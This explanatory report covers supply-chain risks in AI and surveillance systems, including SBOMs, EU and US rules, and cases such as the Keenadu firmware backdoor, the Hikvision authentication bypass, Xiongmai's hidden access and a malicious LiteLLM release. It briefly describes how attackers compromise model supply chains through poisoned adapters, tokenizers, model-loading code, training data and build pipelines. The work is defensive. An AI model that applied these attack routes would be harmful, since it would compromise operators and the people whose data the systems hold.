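# Supply-chain vulnerabilities in AI and surveillance software, and the case for air-gapped deployment

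## The parts of an AI or surveillance system and who supplies them

A surveillance system is a set of networked cameras, one or more servers that record and display the video, and often AI models that search it. The organisation that runs the system makes almost none of these parts. Its supply chain is all the people, organisations and tools that make or deliver them, from the factory that makes the chips to the volunteer who maintains a free software library. Supply-chain security deals with flaws and hidden code in those parts, and with connections that leave a supplier some control over what it has sold.

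Conventional software relies mostly on other people's source code, but an AI system also depends on models, datasets and specialised development platforms, as *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) points out. An operator can check these parts and limit the damage a bad one could do. The most extreme way to limit damage is an air gap, which means the system has no network connection to the outside and data crosses only by deliberate manual transfer. An air gap doesn't fix a part that was already bad when it arrived, so the operator first needs to know what the parts are and where they came from.

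### From the chip to the update service

A network camera is a small computer built around a system on a chip, a single piece of silicon that holds the processor and the video circuits. The company whose brand is on the camera seldom makes the chip. According to ijiwei, a Chinese semiconductor news site, chipmakers including SigmaStar, Goke, Ingenic, Fullhan and Rockchip were competing around 2021 to replace HiSilicon, Huawei's chip business, after US sanctions cut its shipments. The chip designer Ambarella sells several families of camera chips, and a few camera makers, including Axis, use their own, according to the trade magazine asmag. Buyers often cannot tell which chip they have because manufacturers rarely disclose it. *How To See If Your Camera Uses Huawei Hisilicon Chips*, from the video surveillance research outlet IPVM, explains how to open the case and look.

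The GPU server, a machine with the graphics processors that run most AI models, has its own supply chain. For the production Nvidia has begun in the United States, its *2026 Annual Review* (2026) lists TSMC as the chipmaker, Amkor and SPIL as the packagers, and Foxconn and Wistron as the assemblers. Nvidia then sells to server makers, system integrators and distributors, among others. A city that buys one server may have a contract with a reseller but not with any company on that list.

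The layer above the chip is firmware, the software stored in a device that starts it and runs its hardware. Several companies write a camera's firmware. Huawei's *Statement on the Media Reports About the Suspected Security Issues* (2020) describes one such division of work. HiSilicon supplied the chip, a Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), a development kit consisting mainly of drivers (the programs that let an operating system control hardware), and some open-source code for reference. The equipment vendor wrote the applications, including the web page, the video streaming and the upgrade function. Huawei published the statement in its own defence after a researcher reported six vulnerabilities in recorders built on one of its chips, so it had an interest in finding that all six lay in the vendors' code. HiSilicon's kit set no accounts or passwords, and came with a document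 advising vendors to add access controls before mass production, so it was up to the vendor whether the finished device had any.

All the software in a new camera is therefore a pre-installed component, meaning it is already on the device when the buyer receives it. The buyer of a server has more control over what is installed. The firmware comes with the machine, but the operator or a contractor usually installs the operating system, the GPU driver and CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running general computation on its chips. Nvidia also publishes software libraries, ready-made software images, AI models and training data, so one company can supply parts at nearly every level of the same server.

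The next part is open-source packages, which are bundles of reusable code that developers download from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Software that another program needs in order to run is a dependency, and a dependency of a dependency is a transitive dependency. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examined 48 open-source projects that together cover every job in an AI system, all with documented production use, and used standard package tools to work out what each one needs. The projects list 4,664 packages directly, and the total rises to 11,508 when transitive dependencies are included. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and their dependencies another 309 million, or nearly four lines of dependency code for each line in the projects themselves.

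That figure leaves out the transitive dependencies of C and C++ code and anything that loads only at run time, such as GPU drivers, so it is too low for the stack it describes. But the stack includes data collection and model training, and an operator who only runs finished models would install considerably less. Much of the code also arrives in container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. One image can build on several others, and Cesarano and Monperrus observe that no single list then declares all the contents.

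The model is a file of weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A laboratory or company trains the model, but an operator may download a copy from somebody else who has fine-tuned it or reduced its numerical precision to fit a smaller GPU. These modified versions often go by the original's name. Engineers can read source code, but nobody can work out how a model will behave by looking through its weights.

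The operator of an AI system normally never sees the model's training data, which may come from web crawls, commercial suppliers or paid annotators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) treats outside data much as it treats hardware components, since both can carry an attack from further up the supply chain, and describes reliable detection of hostile content as an open research problem. Operators supply data too. A system that answers questions from an organisation's own documents has to split them into passages, use a second, easily overlooked model to convert each passage into numbers, and store the results in a searchable index.

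The application connects these parts. It may be the video management software that staff look at, or the program that passes a question to a language model and shows the answer. A server program usually runs the language model, and a gateway may route requests among several models. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes much of this software as young, fast-changing and run outside well-protected environments, with ordinary weaknesses such as a model server that requires no login.

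The last part is the supplier's update service, which is easy to overlook because it runs on the supplier's machines. The consumer Wi-Fi cameras that Mager and Forte examined for the software company Elastic fetch firmware automatically from the maker's cloud, offer remote technical support, and do not work without an internet connection.

### Accident, attack and supplier control

Any of these parts can carry a vulnerability, which is an unintended flaw that an attacker can use, or a backdoor, which is a hidden way in or hidden behaviour that someone added on purpose. Even if a part has neither, its supplier may retain access. Research often groups these cases together. *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, for example, counts any "adversarial or accidental" condition that undermines a system as a security issue. This grouping is reasonable for a survey but too coarse for an operator deciding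 what to do.

Some supply-chain vulnerabilities are accidental, such as one in vLLM, a program that runs language models on a server and answers requests. In February 2026, GitLab warned in *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) that an attacker could send a malicious video link to a vLLM server running a video model and then execute commands on that machine. The attack combined an error message that revealed a memory address with a fault in an image decoder in OpenCV and FFmpeg, media libraries that vLLM depends on. A default installation required no login. Version 0.14.1 fixes the flaw, according to *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The remedy is ordinary maintenance. The operator has to know that vLLM is running, check its version, update it, and keep untrusted users off the server in the meantime.

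Malicious code calls for a much harsher response. The OSV database publishes records of malicious packages, and the warning in *MAL 2026 5259* is typical. It describes any computer that has the package as "fully compromised" and advises the owner to change every secret stored on it, working from a different computer, and to remove the package, with no guarantee that this removes whatever else the package brought in. Updating to a newer version does not help someone who has already installed the bad one. The credentials (passwords, keys and tokens that prove identity to another system) may have been stolen, so rebuilding the machine is prudent.

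Warnings about malware and warnings about vulnerabilities are published separately. Malware is generally not eligible for a CVE number, the public serial number of a known vulnerability, as the code-hosting company GitHub (2022) explained when it began publishing its own malware notices. A team that watches only the list of CVE numbers can therefore install every patch and still miss a malicious package. The malicious-packages database of OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, excludes vulnerability reports. GitHub's curators check which versions a vulnerability affects before a reviewed notice goes out, but malware notices go out without a human reading them first because "hours matter more than nuance", according to GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*. The resulting malware alerts are opt-in.

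Electric buses offer a clear example of supplier control. Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and its surroundings, tested two of them inside a mountain, out of reach of outside signals. Ruter reported in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that the Chinese maker Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics, and that a mobile connection reached the control system for battery and power. In theory, Yutong could stop a bus. The other bus, from the Dutch firm VDL, could not receive updates over the air. Ruter began building firewalls that keep control local, delaying signals to the bus so that its staff can inspect updates before they arrive, and writing stricter requirements into future purchases.

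Yutong says that stopping a bus remotely is technically impossible, and Ruter has stressed that its finding applies to connected vehicles in general, according to The Straits Times' *China's bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*. Yutong also points to a September 2026 audit for the Danish transit agency Movia, in which it scored top marks on several benchmarks, including software update management. The audit is evidence that the company runs its update channel properly, but weaker evidence about what the company, or someone who had broken into it, could do by misusing the channel. A patch can't remove this risk because the access is an intended feature, and virus scanning would find nothing. A contract, a filter on the connection, or a product built without the connection would help.

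These remedies conflict. Updating quickly fixes known vulnerabilities, but waiting for others to try a release first reduces the risk of installing a poisoned one. Closing the supplier's channel also blocks the fixes that come through it. Outsiders can't always tell which problem a system has. One of the six reports that Huawei answered in 2020 described a fixed password that gave full administrative access. The researcher called it a backdoor, but a shortcut that a developer forgot to remove would look the same.

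### Why one bad part reaches so many systems

When someone installs a package, the package manager downloads it and runs some or all of it under that person's account. Many packages include scripts that run during installation, before anyone has used the software. This code has the same permissions as the user, so if the user can read a folder of access keys, the package can read them too and send them elsewhere over the network. If an administrator installs the package, its code runs with administrator permissions. A hostile package therefore counts as the loss of the whole machine, and NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from the cyber agencies of eight countries, recommends giving software only the minimum permissions its task requires.

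An attacker who takes over one popular package can reach a thousand organisations without breaking into each one, because the registry distributes the same file to everyone who requests it. Most of the victims never chose the package, which came in as a transitive dependency, and many never ran an install command, because automated systems fetch new versions. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) describes the usual pattern as one of stolen credentials and malicious installation scripts. A developer's machine often holds the credentials for publishing other packages, so a malicious script that runs there can give the attacker control of those packages too.

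The build pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code into a published release, is an even better target for attackers. It holds keys to registries and sometimes to live systems, and malicious code inserted there is released with the project's genuine signature. In early 2026, attackers used a route of this kind to publish a malicious release of LiteLLM, a gateway library whose code handles every request that passes through it to a model.

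Hardware also concentrates risk, though more slowly. Ambarella's chip families share one development kit, and HiSilicon gave its kit to many equipment vendors. A flaw in such a kit can appear in products from a dozen brands, so an operator who switches brands may end up with the same flaw.

### An invented example: a city transport authority

A hypothetical transit authority runs 400 networked cameras in its stations and depots. A video management server records the video and shows it to control-room staff. Two GPU servers run a video-analysis model that flags events such as a person on the tracks, and an open-weight language model that staff use to search years of incident reports in plain language.

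| Layer | What the authority has | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and boards | Camera chips, server boards, GPUs | Chip designers, contract factories, server makers |
| Firmware | Software in each camera, server board and GPU | Chip makers and camera brands; server makers; the GPU maker |
| Operating system and drivers | Linux on the servers, GPU driver | Open-source projects, the GPU maker |
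| Open-source packages | Model-serving program, video decoders, their dependencies | Volunteers and companies, through public registries |
| Model files | Video-analysis model, language model, the model that indexes the reports | A video-analytics vendor; model publishers and those who repackage their work |
| Data | Training data; the authority's own incident reports | Mostly unknown for the training data; the authority's staff for the reports |
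| Application | Video management software, report-search tool | A software vendor; a contractor |
| Update service | Camera maker's cloud, software vendor's remote support | The same companies, after the sale |

The authority has contracts with perhaps four of these suppliers: a camera dealer, a server reseller, the video software vendor and the contractor who built the search tool. It has no contract with the people who wrote the packages or trained the language model, which it downloaded free, and they have no duty to notify anyone of a problem. Its exposure also varies by component. The incident reports contain the names of passengers and staff, and any package that runs under the search tool's account can read them. The cameras store little data, but if their maker can push firmware, one update reaches all 400 of them.

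## Listing every component

An operator can't patch a part that nobody knows is there, so the work starts with an inventory. The usual form is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a product, with their versions. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies, most of them outside the United States, issued the current baseline in July 2026. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) has 17 fields, up from seven in 2021. Eight describe each component and nine describe the list itself, for example who made it and with which tool. An entry for vLLM, the model-serving program with the February 2026 flaw, might look like this (simplified, with an invented hash):

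```
vllm | version 0.14.0 | producer: vLLM project | licence: Apache-2.0
identifier: pkg:pypi/vllm@0.14.0
hash: SHA-256 4be1...a97c
depends on: opencv-python-headless, torch, transformers
```

The identifier gives the registry, name and version in a standard form that a program can look up. The hash is a fingerprint that a cryptographic function computes from the file. Anyone with the file can recompute it, and a different result means a different file. Each package on the last line gets its own entry, which lists its dependencies, so the list forms a tree.

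### Lists from source code and lists from binaries

A developer who has the source code can run a tool that builds an SBOM from the project's own records. Most projects have a manifest, which lists their direct dependencies. Many also have a lock file, which records the exact version of every package the package manager chose, including transitive dependencies.

The buyer of a camera has only the finished firmware, a binary file of machine code. A binary analysis tool unpacks it and searches for traces, such as file names, version numbers embedded in the text, and files with known hashes. Much of this evidence disappears when a compiler turns source code into machine code. A library that the compiler merges into a larger program may leave no file name behind, and a few dozen lines copied from another project leave none of these traces. CISA wants SBOM authors to record copied code as a dependency,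 but only someone with the source code can do that reliably.

A component list made from a binary is less complete than one made from source code, but it describes what the maker shipped. A list made from source can include test tools that never reach the product and omit components that the build adds. CISA asks whoever makes a list to state whether they made it before or after the build, and suggests binary analysis to find components that a supplier left off its list.

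SBOM generators can also produce different dependency lists for the same project. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* cites a 2023 study that found this when it ran six generators on 26 open-source Java projects. The study covers one language and tool versions that are now old, but it is a good reason to compare two tools before relying on either. The new baseline leaves checks of accuracy and completeness out of scope. A digital signature proves who made the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is correct.

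### How far one package spreads

Installing vLLM also installs OpenCV and FFmpeg, the two media libraries behind the February flaw. OpenCV's standard Python package includes its own compiled copy of FFmpeg, so a tool that reads only Python's package records will list OpenCV but not FFmpeg.

The number of dependencies a package installs depends on the machine and the date. Packages usually accept a range of versions of each dependency, and the package manager normally installs the newest that fits, so the same command can install a different set a week later. A server with a GPU also needs packages that a laptop doesn't. The operator should generate the list from its own installation and regenerate it after every update, which matches CISA's advice that each version should have its own SBOM.

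### What a list for an AI system adds

An ordinary SBOM covers the code around a model but has no fields for the model's history or its training data. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for an SBOM for AI, which supplement the general SBOM fields.

For each model, the list should give the name, version, producer, hash of the weights, and lineage (the earlier model it was fine-tuned or distilled from). A model can have several producers, since one company may have trained it and another fine-tuned it. If the producer of an open-weight model publishes a hash of the original file, the operator can check whether its copy has been altered. A matching hash doesn't show how the model behaves, which requires separate tests.

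For each dataset, the list should record where the data came from, how the producer collected and labelled it, and whether it contains personal or other sensitive information. Other fields cover the software that runs the system, including firmware, and the outside services it sends data to. Anyone who plans to cut a system off from the internet can use the list of outside services to see what will stop working.

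Adapters and tokenizers are small files that are easy to miss. An adapter is a set of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour without replacing it, and a tokenizer splits text into the units that the model processes. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, include malicious adapters, manipulated tokenizers and unsafe model code among the ways an attacker can compromise a packaged model. Each adapter, tokenizer and piece of model code should have its own entry and hash. This includes the code that loads the model, since some models come with scripts that run on the operator's machine.

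The G7 group concedes that a list alone does not secure anything, and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

### Matching the list to known flaws

A scanner looks up each identifier on the list in a vulnerability database, where an entry normally gives a product and a range of affected versions. The sample entry above would set off an alert because it lists vLLM 0.14.0, and the fix came in 0.14.1. The lookup takes seconds and is the main reason to keep an SBOM, but it depends entirely on names and version numbers.

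In early 2021 this method led to a public dispute about cameras made by Hikvision, a large Chinese manufacturer. According to IPVM's *Hikvision Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Reported By Lithuania Government* (2021), Lithuania's National Cyber Security Centre took apart the firmware of one model and checked its software versions against lists of known flaws. It counted 95 vulnerabilities in 11 packages, 32 of which scored above 6.5 out of 10 for severity. OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections, accounted for 45, including three with the maximum score. The centre did not try to exploit any of them. It also checked a camera from the Swedish maker Axis, whose factory firmware had 53 known vulnerabilities and whose latest firmware had none. Hikvision had released newer firmware than the version tested by the time IPVM wrote, so the comparison with Axis is not quite even.

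Hikvision replied that matching components by name and version can produce false alarms on embedded devices, for three reasons. The vulnerable code may not have been compiled into the firmware. It may be in a module that the camera never uses. Or the maker may have backported the fix (copied it into its old version of the library) without changing the version number.

All of these things happen, and companies that maintain Linux systems routinely backport fixes. But Hikvision has the source code, so it could have stated which reason applied to each of the 95 findings. It gave only a general assurance that patches and other measures keep the flaws from affecting the device. Nobody outside the company can tell from this exchange whether the camera had 90 real vulnerabilities or none, so the matches are best treated as questions to put to the maker.

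Hikvision's second reason is reachability, meaning whether an attacker's input can get to the flawed code. The vLLM attack, for instance, needed a server running a video model. A server that runs only a text model may have the same decoder on its disk but never pass a video to it. The alert is correct for both servers, but the video server needs an update the same day, while the text server can probably wait for the next maintenance window. If someone later loads a video model on the text server, the flaw becomes reachable there too, even though the component list has not changed.

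Producers can now publish this kind of judgement in a standard format, Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). A VEX document records whether a particular vulnerability affects a particular product, and a scanner can use it to drop alerts that don't apply. This saves customers a lot of work if they trust the producer. If they don't, as with the Lithuanian cameras, they have only the producer's word, but the claim is specific enough for an independent tester to check.

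Misses get less attention than false alarms because nobody sees them. A flaw in the FFmpeg copy inside OpenCV triggers no alert if FFmpeg is not on the list. A listed component can also be missed if the database and the SBOM use different names for it, and CISA acknowledges that there is still no universal way of identifying software. CISA says that if a component is not listed, the SBOM's recipient should be able to conclude that a new vulnerability in it does not affect them. That conclusion is safe only if the list is complete, and the baseline has no test for completeness.

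### What the law requires

The European Union has the strictest rules. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network, and its requirements take effect in two stages.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products and any severe security incident. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for an incident. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a platform that is now live (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

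Manufacturers must also notify affected users, and the duty covers products already on the market, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. But the text of the act on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, counts a flaw as "actively exploited" only if the manufacturer establishes that a malicious actor has used it, and exempts flaws found in good-faith testing. The Lithuanian study alone would not have required Hikvision to report any of its 95 findings. A severe incident, by contrast, can include an attacker getting malicious code into the channel that delivers a manufacturer's updates.

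The duty to draw up an SBOM begins on 11 December 2027, along with most of the act's other obligations. According to the explainer *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*, the list must cover at least the top-level dependencies. For a product built on vLLM, a list that stops there could leave out both OpenCV and FFmpeg. The manufacturer must give the SBOM to market surveillance authorities on a reasoned request but need not publish it. Under the annex on user information, reproduced in Springlex (2024), it must tell users where to find the SBOM only if it has decided to share one. Products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 fall under these duties only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them, so a camera bought in 2026 may never need an SBOM.

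US federal policy has moved the other way. In January 2026 the White House budget director withdrew a 2022 policy on software suppliers that he called "unproven and burdensome" (Vought, 2026, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*). Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, but they can choose whether their contracts require a current SBOM on request.

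The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has a separate clause for purchases of language models. Since 19 October 2026 it has applied to certain contracts in which government data goes into or comes out of a model. The clause covers notices of model changes and duties that contractors must pass down to subcontractors, and it can hold contractors responsible for models they do not control, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The CISA baseline and the G7 elements create no legal duty in any country.

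### The transport authority's lists

The hypothetical transport authority can start its list without asking anyone. It records the brand, model and firmware version of each of its 400 cameras, because advisories usually identify cameras that way. On the two GPU servers, it can run an SBOM tool, preferably two, on the installed software and compute a hash of each model file.

For everything else, the authority has to rely on its contracts. Neither the EU act nor the federal memorandum gives a city the right to see a supplier's SBOM, so the authority has to request one in its next purchase or renewal. It should ask the camera dealer, the video software vendor and the search-tool contractor for a list with every release, in SPDX or CycloneDX, the two common formats. The list should cover transitive dependencies and come with VEX statements for known flaws. The contract should also adopt CISA's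 rule that an SBOM's author must mark each missing item as either unknown or withheld. The authority may want to replace a vendor that doesn't know what is in its own product, but negotiate with one that is withholding the information.

The contractor can probably comply, since it assembled the search tool from public packages. The camera dealer's case is harder because it resells a device whose maker may have received the chip company's drivers only in compiled form. Part of the list could therefore be marked "unknown" even if everyone cooperates. The authority can run a binary analysis tool on the firmware to check the maker's list for obvious omissions.

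For the language model, the authority can list only what the publisher has documented, and most of the training-data fields will be marked "unknown". The camera maker's cloud service won't be on any of these lists, because its software runs on the maker's computers and can change without any new release reaching the authority.

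## Software pre-installed in cameras and other devices

A supplier can list only the components it knows about, and the company whose name is on a camera may have written none of the software inside. A buyer who wants more certainty has to examine the device, and knowing how so much outside code gets in helps with that.

### From the chip maker to the brand

Besides the kernel and drivers, a chip maker's kit contains aids for the engineers who build the product. Huawei's *Technical Analysis Report on the Suspected Security Issue* (2020) lists three in the reference code for its HiSilicon camera chips, which are a serial port, a hardware debugging interface called JTAG, and Telnet, an old service for logging in to a machine over a network. Huawei calls this common industry practice, and says that Telnet is off by default and that it strongly advises vendors to delete it before mass production.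 If a vendor doesn't, the cameras it sells still contain Telnet.

A contract manufacturer or platform company turns the chip into a working camera and writes most of the remaining firmware. Many brands then buy the finished design and put their own logo on it, an arrangement called white labelling. Xiongmai, a manufacturer in Hangzhou, sold only this way. SEC Consult's *Millions Of Xiongmai Video Surveillance Devices Can Be Hacked Via Cloud Feature* lists more than a hundred brands that sold Xiongmai devices. The Xiongmai name did not appear on the box, in the manual or on the login page.

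The hardware addresses of these devices were misleading too. The first half of a network device's hardware address identifies its manufacturer, but Xiongmai used prefixes that belong to other companies, including Cisco-Linksys and the printing-press maker Koenig & Bauer. Operators commonly scan a network for these prefixes to build an inventory, and those who did would have recorded the wrong manufacturer.

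Resellers sometimes change the software again. In *Hikvision Cameras* (2017), the US agency CISA warned about "grey market" cameras, which are sold through unauthorised channels and often run firmware that Hikvision did not write. Their owners may be unable to install Hikvision's security updates. Server firmware has a similar supply chain, with fewer and larger companies.

### Planted code: Keenadu and BADBOX 2.0

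The most detailed public account of code planted during manufacture concerns a backdoor in Android tablets, which the Russian security company Kaspersky named Keenadu. Kaspersky first disclosed it in late December 2025 and published its full analysis in February 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). Kaspersky's *Divide and conquer* traces the backdoor to the firmware of tablets from several brands but names only Alldocube.

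The attack began when someone added a precompiled library to the firmware's source repository, in a folder for proprietary code from the chip maker MediaTek. The library was named to look like a MediaTek component, but MediaTek has no such component. The build pipeline then merged it into a core Android library that every app uses. The only change to the affected function, which writes messages to the system log, was one extra call.

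Android starts every app as a copy of a parent process called Zygote. Because Zygote loads the altered library, each app starts with the backdoor inside it. Android normally keeps apps apart, so that a game cannot read a banking app's data, but that separation does not stop code that runs inside both. One copy of Keenadu runs in the process that controls the system. From there it can grant or revoke any app's permissions, report the tablet's location and load further modules into any app its operators choose.

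All the Alldocube firmware that Kaspersky examined carried valid digital signatures, which covered the malicious library because it was added before signing. Kaspersky took the signatures as evidence that the attackers probably got in at the build stage, since an intruder who had broken into only the update server would not normally have had the signing key. The attackers remain unidentified, and Kaspersky thinks the brands may not have known that their tablets were infected.

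One Alldocube model had the backdoor in firmware dated 18 August 2023 and in every later version Kaspersky checked, including some released after Alldocube had publicly admitted finding malware in one of its tablets. The first firmware for a sister model, released in November 2023, was clean, but every later version through May 2024 was infected. A buyer who tested that tablet at launch would have found nothing, then installed the backdoor with an update. Kaspersky has since checked several new versions at Alldocube's request and found them clean.

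Keenadu also spread in other ways. On some devices, Kaspersky found a version of its loader, the part that fetches further modules, inside the facial-recognition app that unlocks the screen. The app contained trained face-recognition models, and the loader ran whenever the screen went on or off, charging began or a network became available. Kaspersky had not seen a Trojan in a facial-recognition service before. It does not suggest that the operators wanted the face data, and they may have chosen the app simply because it is always present and running. Smart-camera apps on Google Play with more than 300,000 combined downloads contained a related module. Google removed them after Kaspersky's warning.

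Most of the modules Kaspersky recovered make money from advertising by clicking on ads, claiming commission for app installations and redirecting browser searches. The browser module also sends the attackers whatever the user types into the search bar. Kaspersky counted 13,715 users who had encountered Keenadu or one of its modules. The real total is presumably higher, because the count covers only Kaspersky's customers, but it also includes people with clean firmware who encountered only a module, through an ordinary app. Sophos, a British security company, detected Keenadu activity on Android devices in late February 2026. Owners cannot remove the infected library themselves, because the tablet will not start without it. Kaspersky advises them to install clean firmware, or to stop using the tablet until clean firmware is available.

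*Backdoor Built into Android Firmware*, by the security writer Schneier, relays Google's confirmation that criminals had installed a backdoor called Triada on Android devices in 2017, before the devices left the factory. BADBOX 2.0 is larger than Keenadu or the known factory cases of Triada. The security firm HUMAN described it in March 2025 as a network of more than a million cheap Android devices, many of them TV boxes that Google had never certified, and Google put the number above ten million when it sued the operators that July. Some of the devices were infected before sale, and others picked up the malware from apps during setup. Kaspersky found signs that a variant of BADBOX had installed Keenadu on some devices.

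### Neglected code: a flaw from 2002 in a 2026 camera

The Wansview WVC Q5, a cheap indoor camera that its maker sells as a baby monitor, pet camera and home security device, was vulnerable without anyone having planted anything in it. *A 20-Year-Old IoT Vulnerability Is Still Shipping in a 2026 Home Camera* (Pesce, 2026) describes how the security company Finite State bought one, extracted its firmware and found a small free web server with a flaw that has been public since 2002.

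The web server provided saved video images from one folder. It built each file's location from the incoming request and never checked that the result was still inside that folder, so anyone on the same network could retrieve files from elsewhere on the camera without logging in. The server also had permission to read every file on the device. The testers obtained the system password, the administrator's login and an access token for the maker's cloud service, which holds the live video. They also copied the web server program and found two ways to crash the camera remotely, but ran out of time before they could determine whether either would give full control of the camera.

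Pesce sees no sabotage here, and the evidence supports that view. The flaw had a public catalogue number and a freely available exploit, and the server included its name and version in every reply, so it would have been a poorly hidden backdoor. More likely, a developer picked a small program that worked and never looked at it again. The platform company AjCloud built the base device, and Wansview added its name. A second manufacturer, IOTECH, became known only when Finite State reported the flaw. Each company apparently relied on the one before it, although checking the server's name and version against a public database would have exposed the problem.

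Wansview removed the web server, rebuilt the video feature without it and sent customers the fix automatically. That is a better response than most camera owners get, but a camera with no internet connection would not have received the fix. Finite State confirmed the fix only on this product. Other brands use the same base, and it would be unsafe to assume they have repaired theirs.

### Undocumented access and the argument over intent

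In March 2017 a researcher who goes by Monte Crypto discovered that many Hikvision cameras would accept a specially formed web request without checking the password, and treat it as coming from any user it named, including the administrator. An attacker could watch the video, create accounts, replace the firmware, or download a file containing every user's password. The fault had existed since at least 2014. Hikvision's *Privilege-Escalation Vulnerability* (2017), a notice to customers that month, called it a "code error" that could matter under "fairly uncommon circumstances". CISA's advisory rated its severity 10.0 out of 10. In *Hikvision Backdoor Exploit*, written for IPVM, Karas (2017) argued that the notice had seriously misled dealers, and reported that more than 60 per cent of Hikvision cameras were still vulnerable six months after the fix.

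Monte Crypto (2017), in *Access control bypass in Hikvision IP Cameras*, gave evidence both for and against the bypass being deliberate. Four pieces of firmware code handled outside requests with nearly identical login checks, but only one contained the extra instruction to skip the check. That instruction was so obvious that developers and testers should have noticed it within three years. On the other hand, nobody had tried to hide it, as one would expect someone planting a backdoor to do, and cameras for the Chinese market also had it. Hikvision said a developer had left in debugging code by mistake.

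The earliest repaired version listed in Hikvision's notice is dated 23 January 2017, about six weeks before Monte Crypto reported the flaw, so Hikvision had already removed the code from new firmware by then. A developer clearing out old test code could explain this, but so could a company quietly withdrawing a backdoor. It is easy to read too much into such clues. A software developer commenting under Karas's article took the bypass string's complicated appearance as a sign of intent, then changed their mind on learning that it was a simple test login in a standard encoding. A mistake is a plausible explanation that nobody has publicly disproved, but the question is still open.

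The remote access built into Xiongmai's recorders is harder to explain as an oversight. In February 2020, a researcher writing on the technology site Habr traced it through several generations of firmware. Early versions left a login service open to the network, with a fixed password. Later versions closed the service but reopened it on receiving a particular command. The newest versions required proof of a secret key before obeying the command, but the default key was the same on every device. Hiding the service and then restricting access to it was deliberate, though the purpose may only have been remote repair. The researcher first blamed HiSilicon, which makes the recorders' chips, but corrected this after others traced the code to Xiongmai. Xiongmai acknowledged a vulnerability, while the researcher continued to call it a backdoor.

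In 2018, SEC Consult found an undocumented account on Xiongmai devices. Anyone who knew of it could log in through the maker's cloud service, which was on by default, even if the owner had changed the administrator's password. According to SEC Consult, Xiongmai had seven months' notice and fixed nothing. CISA's *Hangzhou Xiongmai Technology Co., Ltd XMeye P2P Cloud Server* also records that the maker offered no remedy and advises owners to change the hidden account's password as well as their own.

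The Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, came with a remote-access service that started every time the robot did. According to *Unitree Go1 Backdoor Control Channel* (2025), an advisory from the security research group AHA!, the service opened a tunnel to the outside that let anyone with a valid key, including the manufacturer, control the robot and reach other machines on its network. The documentation did not mention the service, and customers had no chance to refuse it. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that anyone who found the service's public web interface could see where the robots were and watch the live cameras of those online, without logging in. Robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been vulnerable at some point.

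Andreas Makris, who found the tunnel with Kevin Finisterre, told Axios that the pair could not say whether Unitree had meant to build a surveillance tool or had just done "sloppy programming". John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the US House committee on China, called the tunnel "intentional and dangerous". Unitree said hackers had illegally obtained the management key, called such tunnels common in robots, and shut the service down. The tunnel was clearly installed on purpose, since it had its own start-up entry, but the evidence does not establish that Unitree used it to spy on customers.

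Makris returned to the question after finding a later flaw in Unitree's robots, telling IEEE Spectrum, in *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, that malice and sloppiness are "equally bad". That is true for someone who already owns the robot and has to deal with the flaw. But a buyer choosing a supplier for the next ten years has reason to care about the difference, because a careless company can learn to test its products, while testing won't help if the company wants the access.

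### Surveillance cameras under scrutiny and attack

These problems extend beyond Chinese companies and cheap products. Flock Safety, an American company, sells licence-plate cameras to police departments and other customers. In November 2025 the researcher Jon Gaines published a white paper collecting security findings on Flock's plate readers, audio detectors and computing units, and on the Android apps that run on them. The Security Ledger's *AI Surveillance* (2025), a podcast with Gaines and the YouTuber Benn Jordan, attributes the weaknesses to cost-driven design, outdated software and poor controls.

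Flock Safety replied that Gaines had informed it of the vulnerabilities earlier in 2025, and that it had sent customers an advisory and registered them in the public CVE system. *Has Flock Been Hacked?*, published by the critics who run Have I Been Flocked, quotes Gaines's report that after nine months the company had not confirmed whether it had fixed any of the reported problems or planned to. The critics also accuse Flock of doing nothing except play the problems down, which is hard to reconcile with the public registration. Their criticism about the fixes is stronger, because customers can do little with a list of flaws unless they know which ones remain.

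Jordan and Gaines also found a simpler failure, in which some of Flock's AI-powered cameras were streaming to the open internet. 404 Media watched one zoom in on a man rollerblading in Brookhaven, Georgia, and follow him. The picture was sharp enough to show which video he was watching on his phone. Reading the firmware might not have revealed the exposure, because a camera with faultless software can still be connected to the wrong network.

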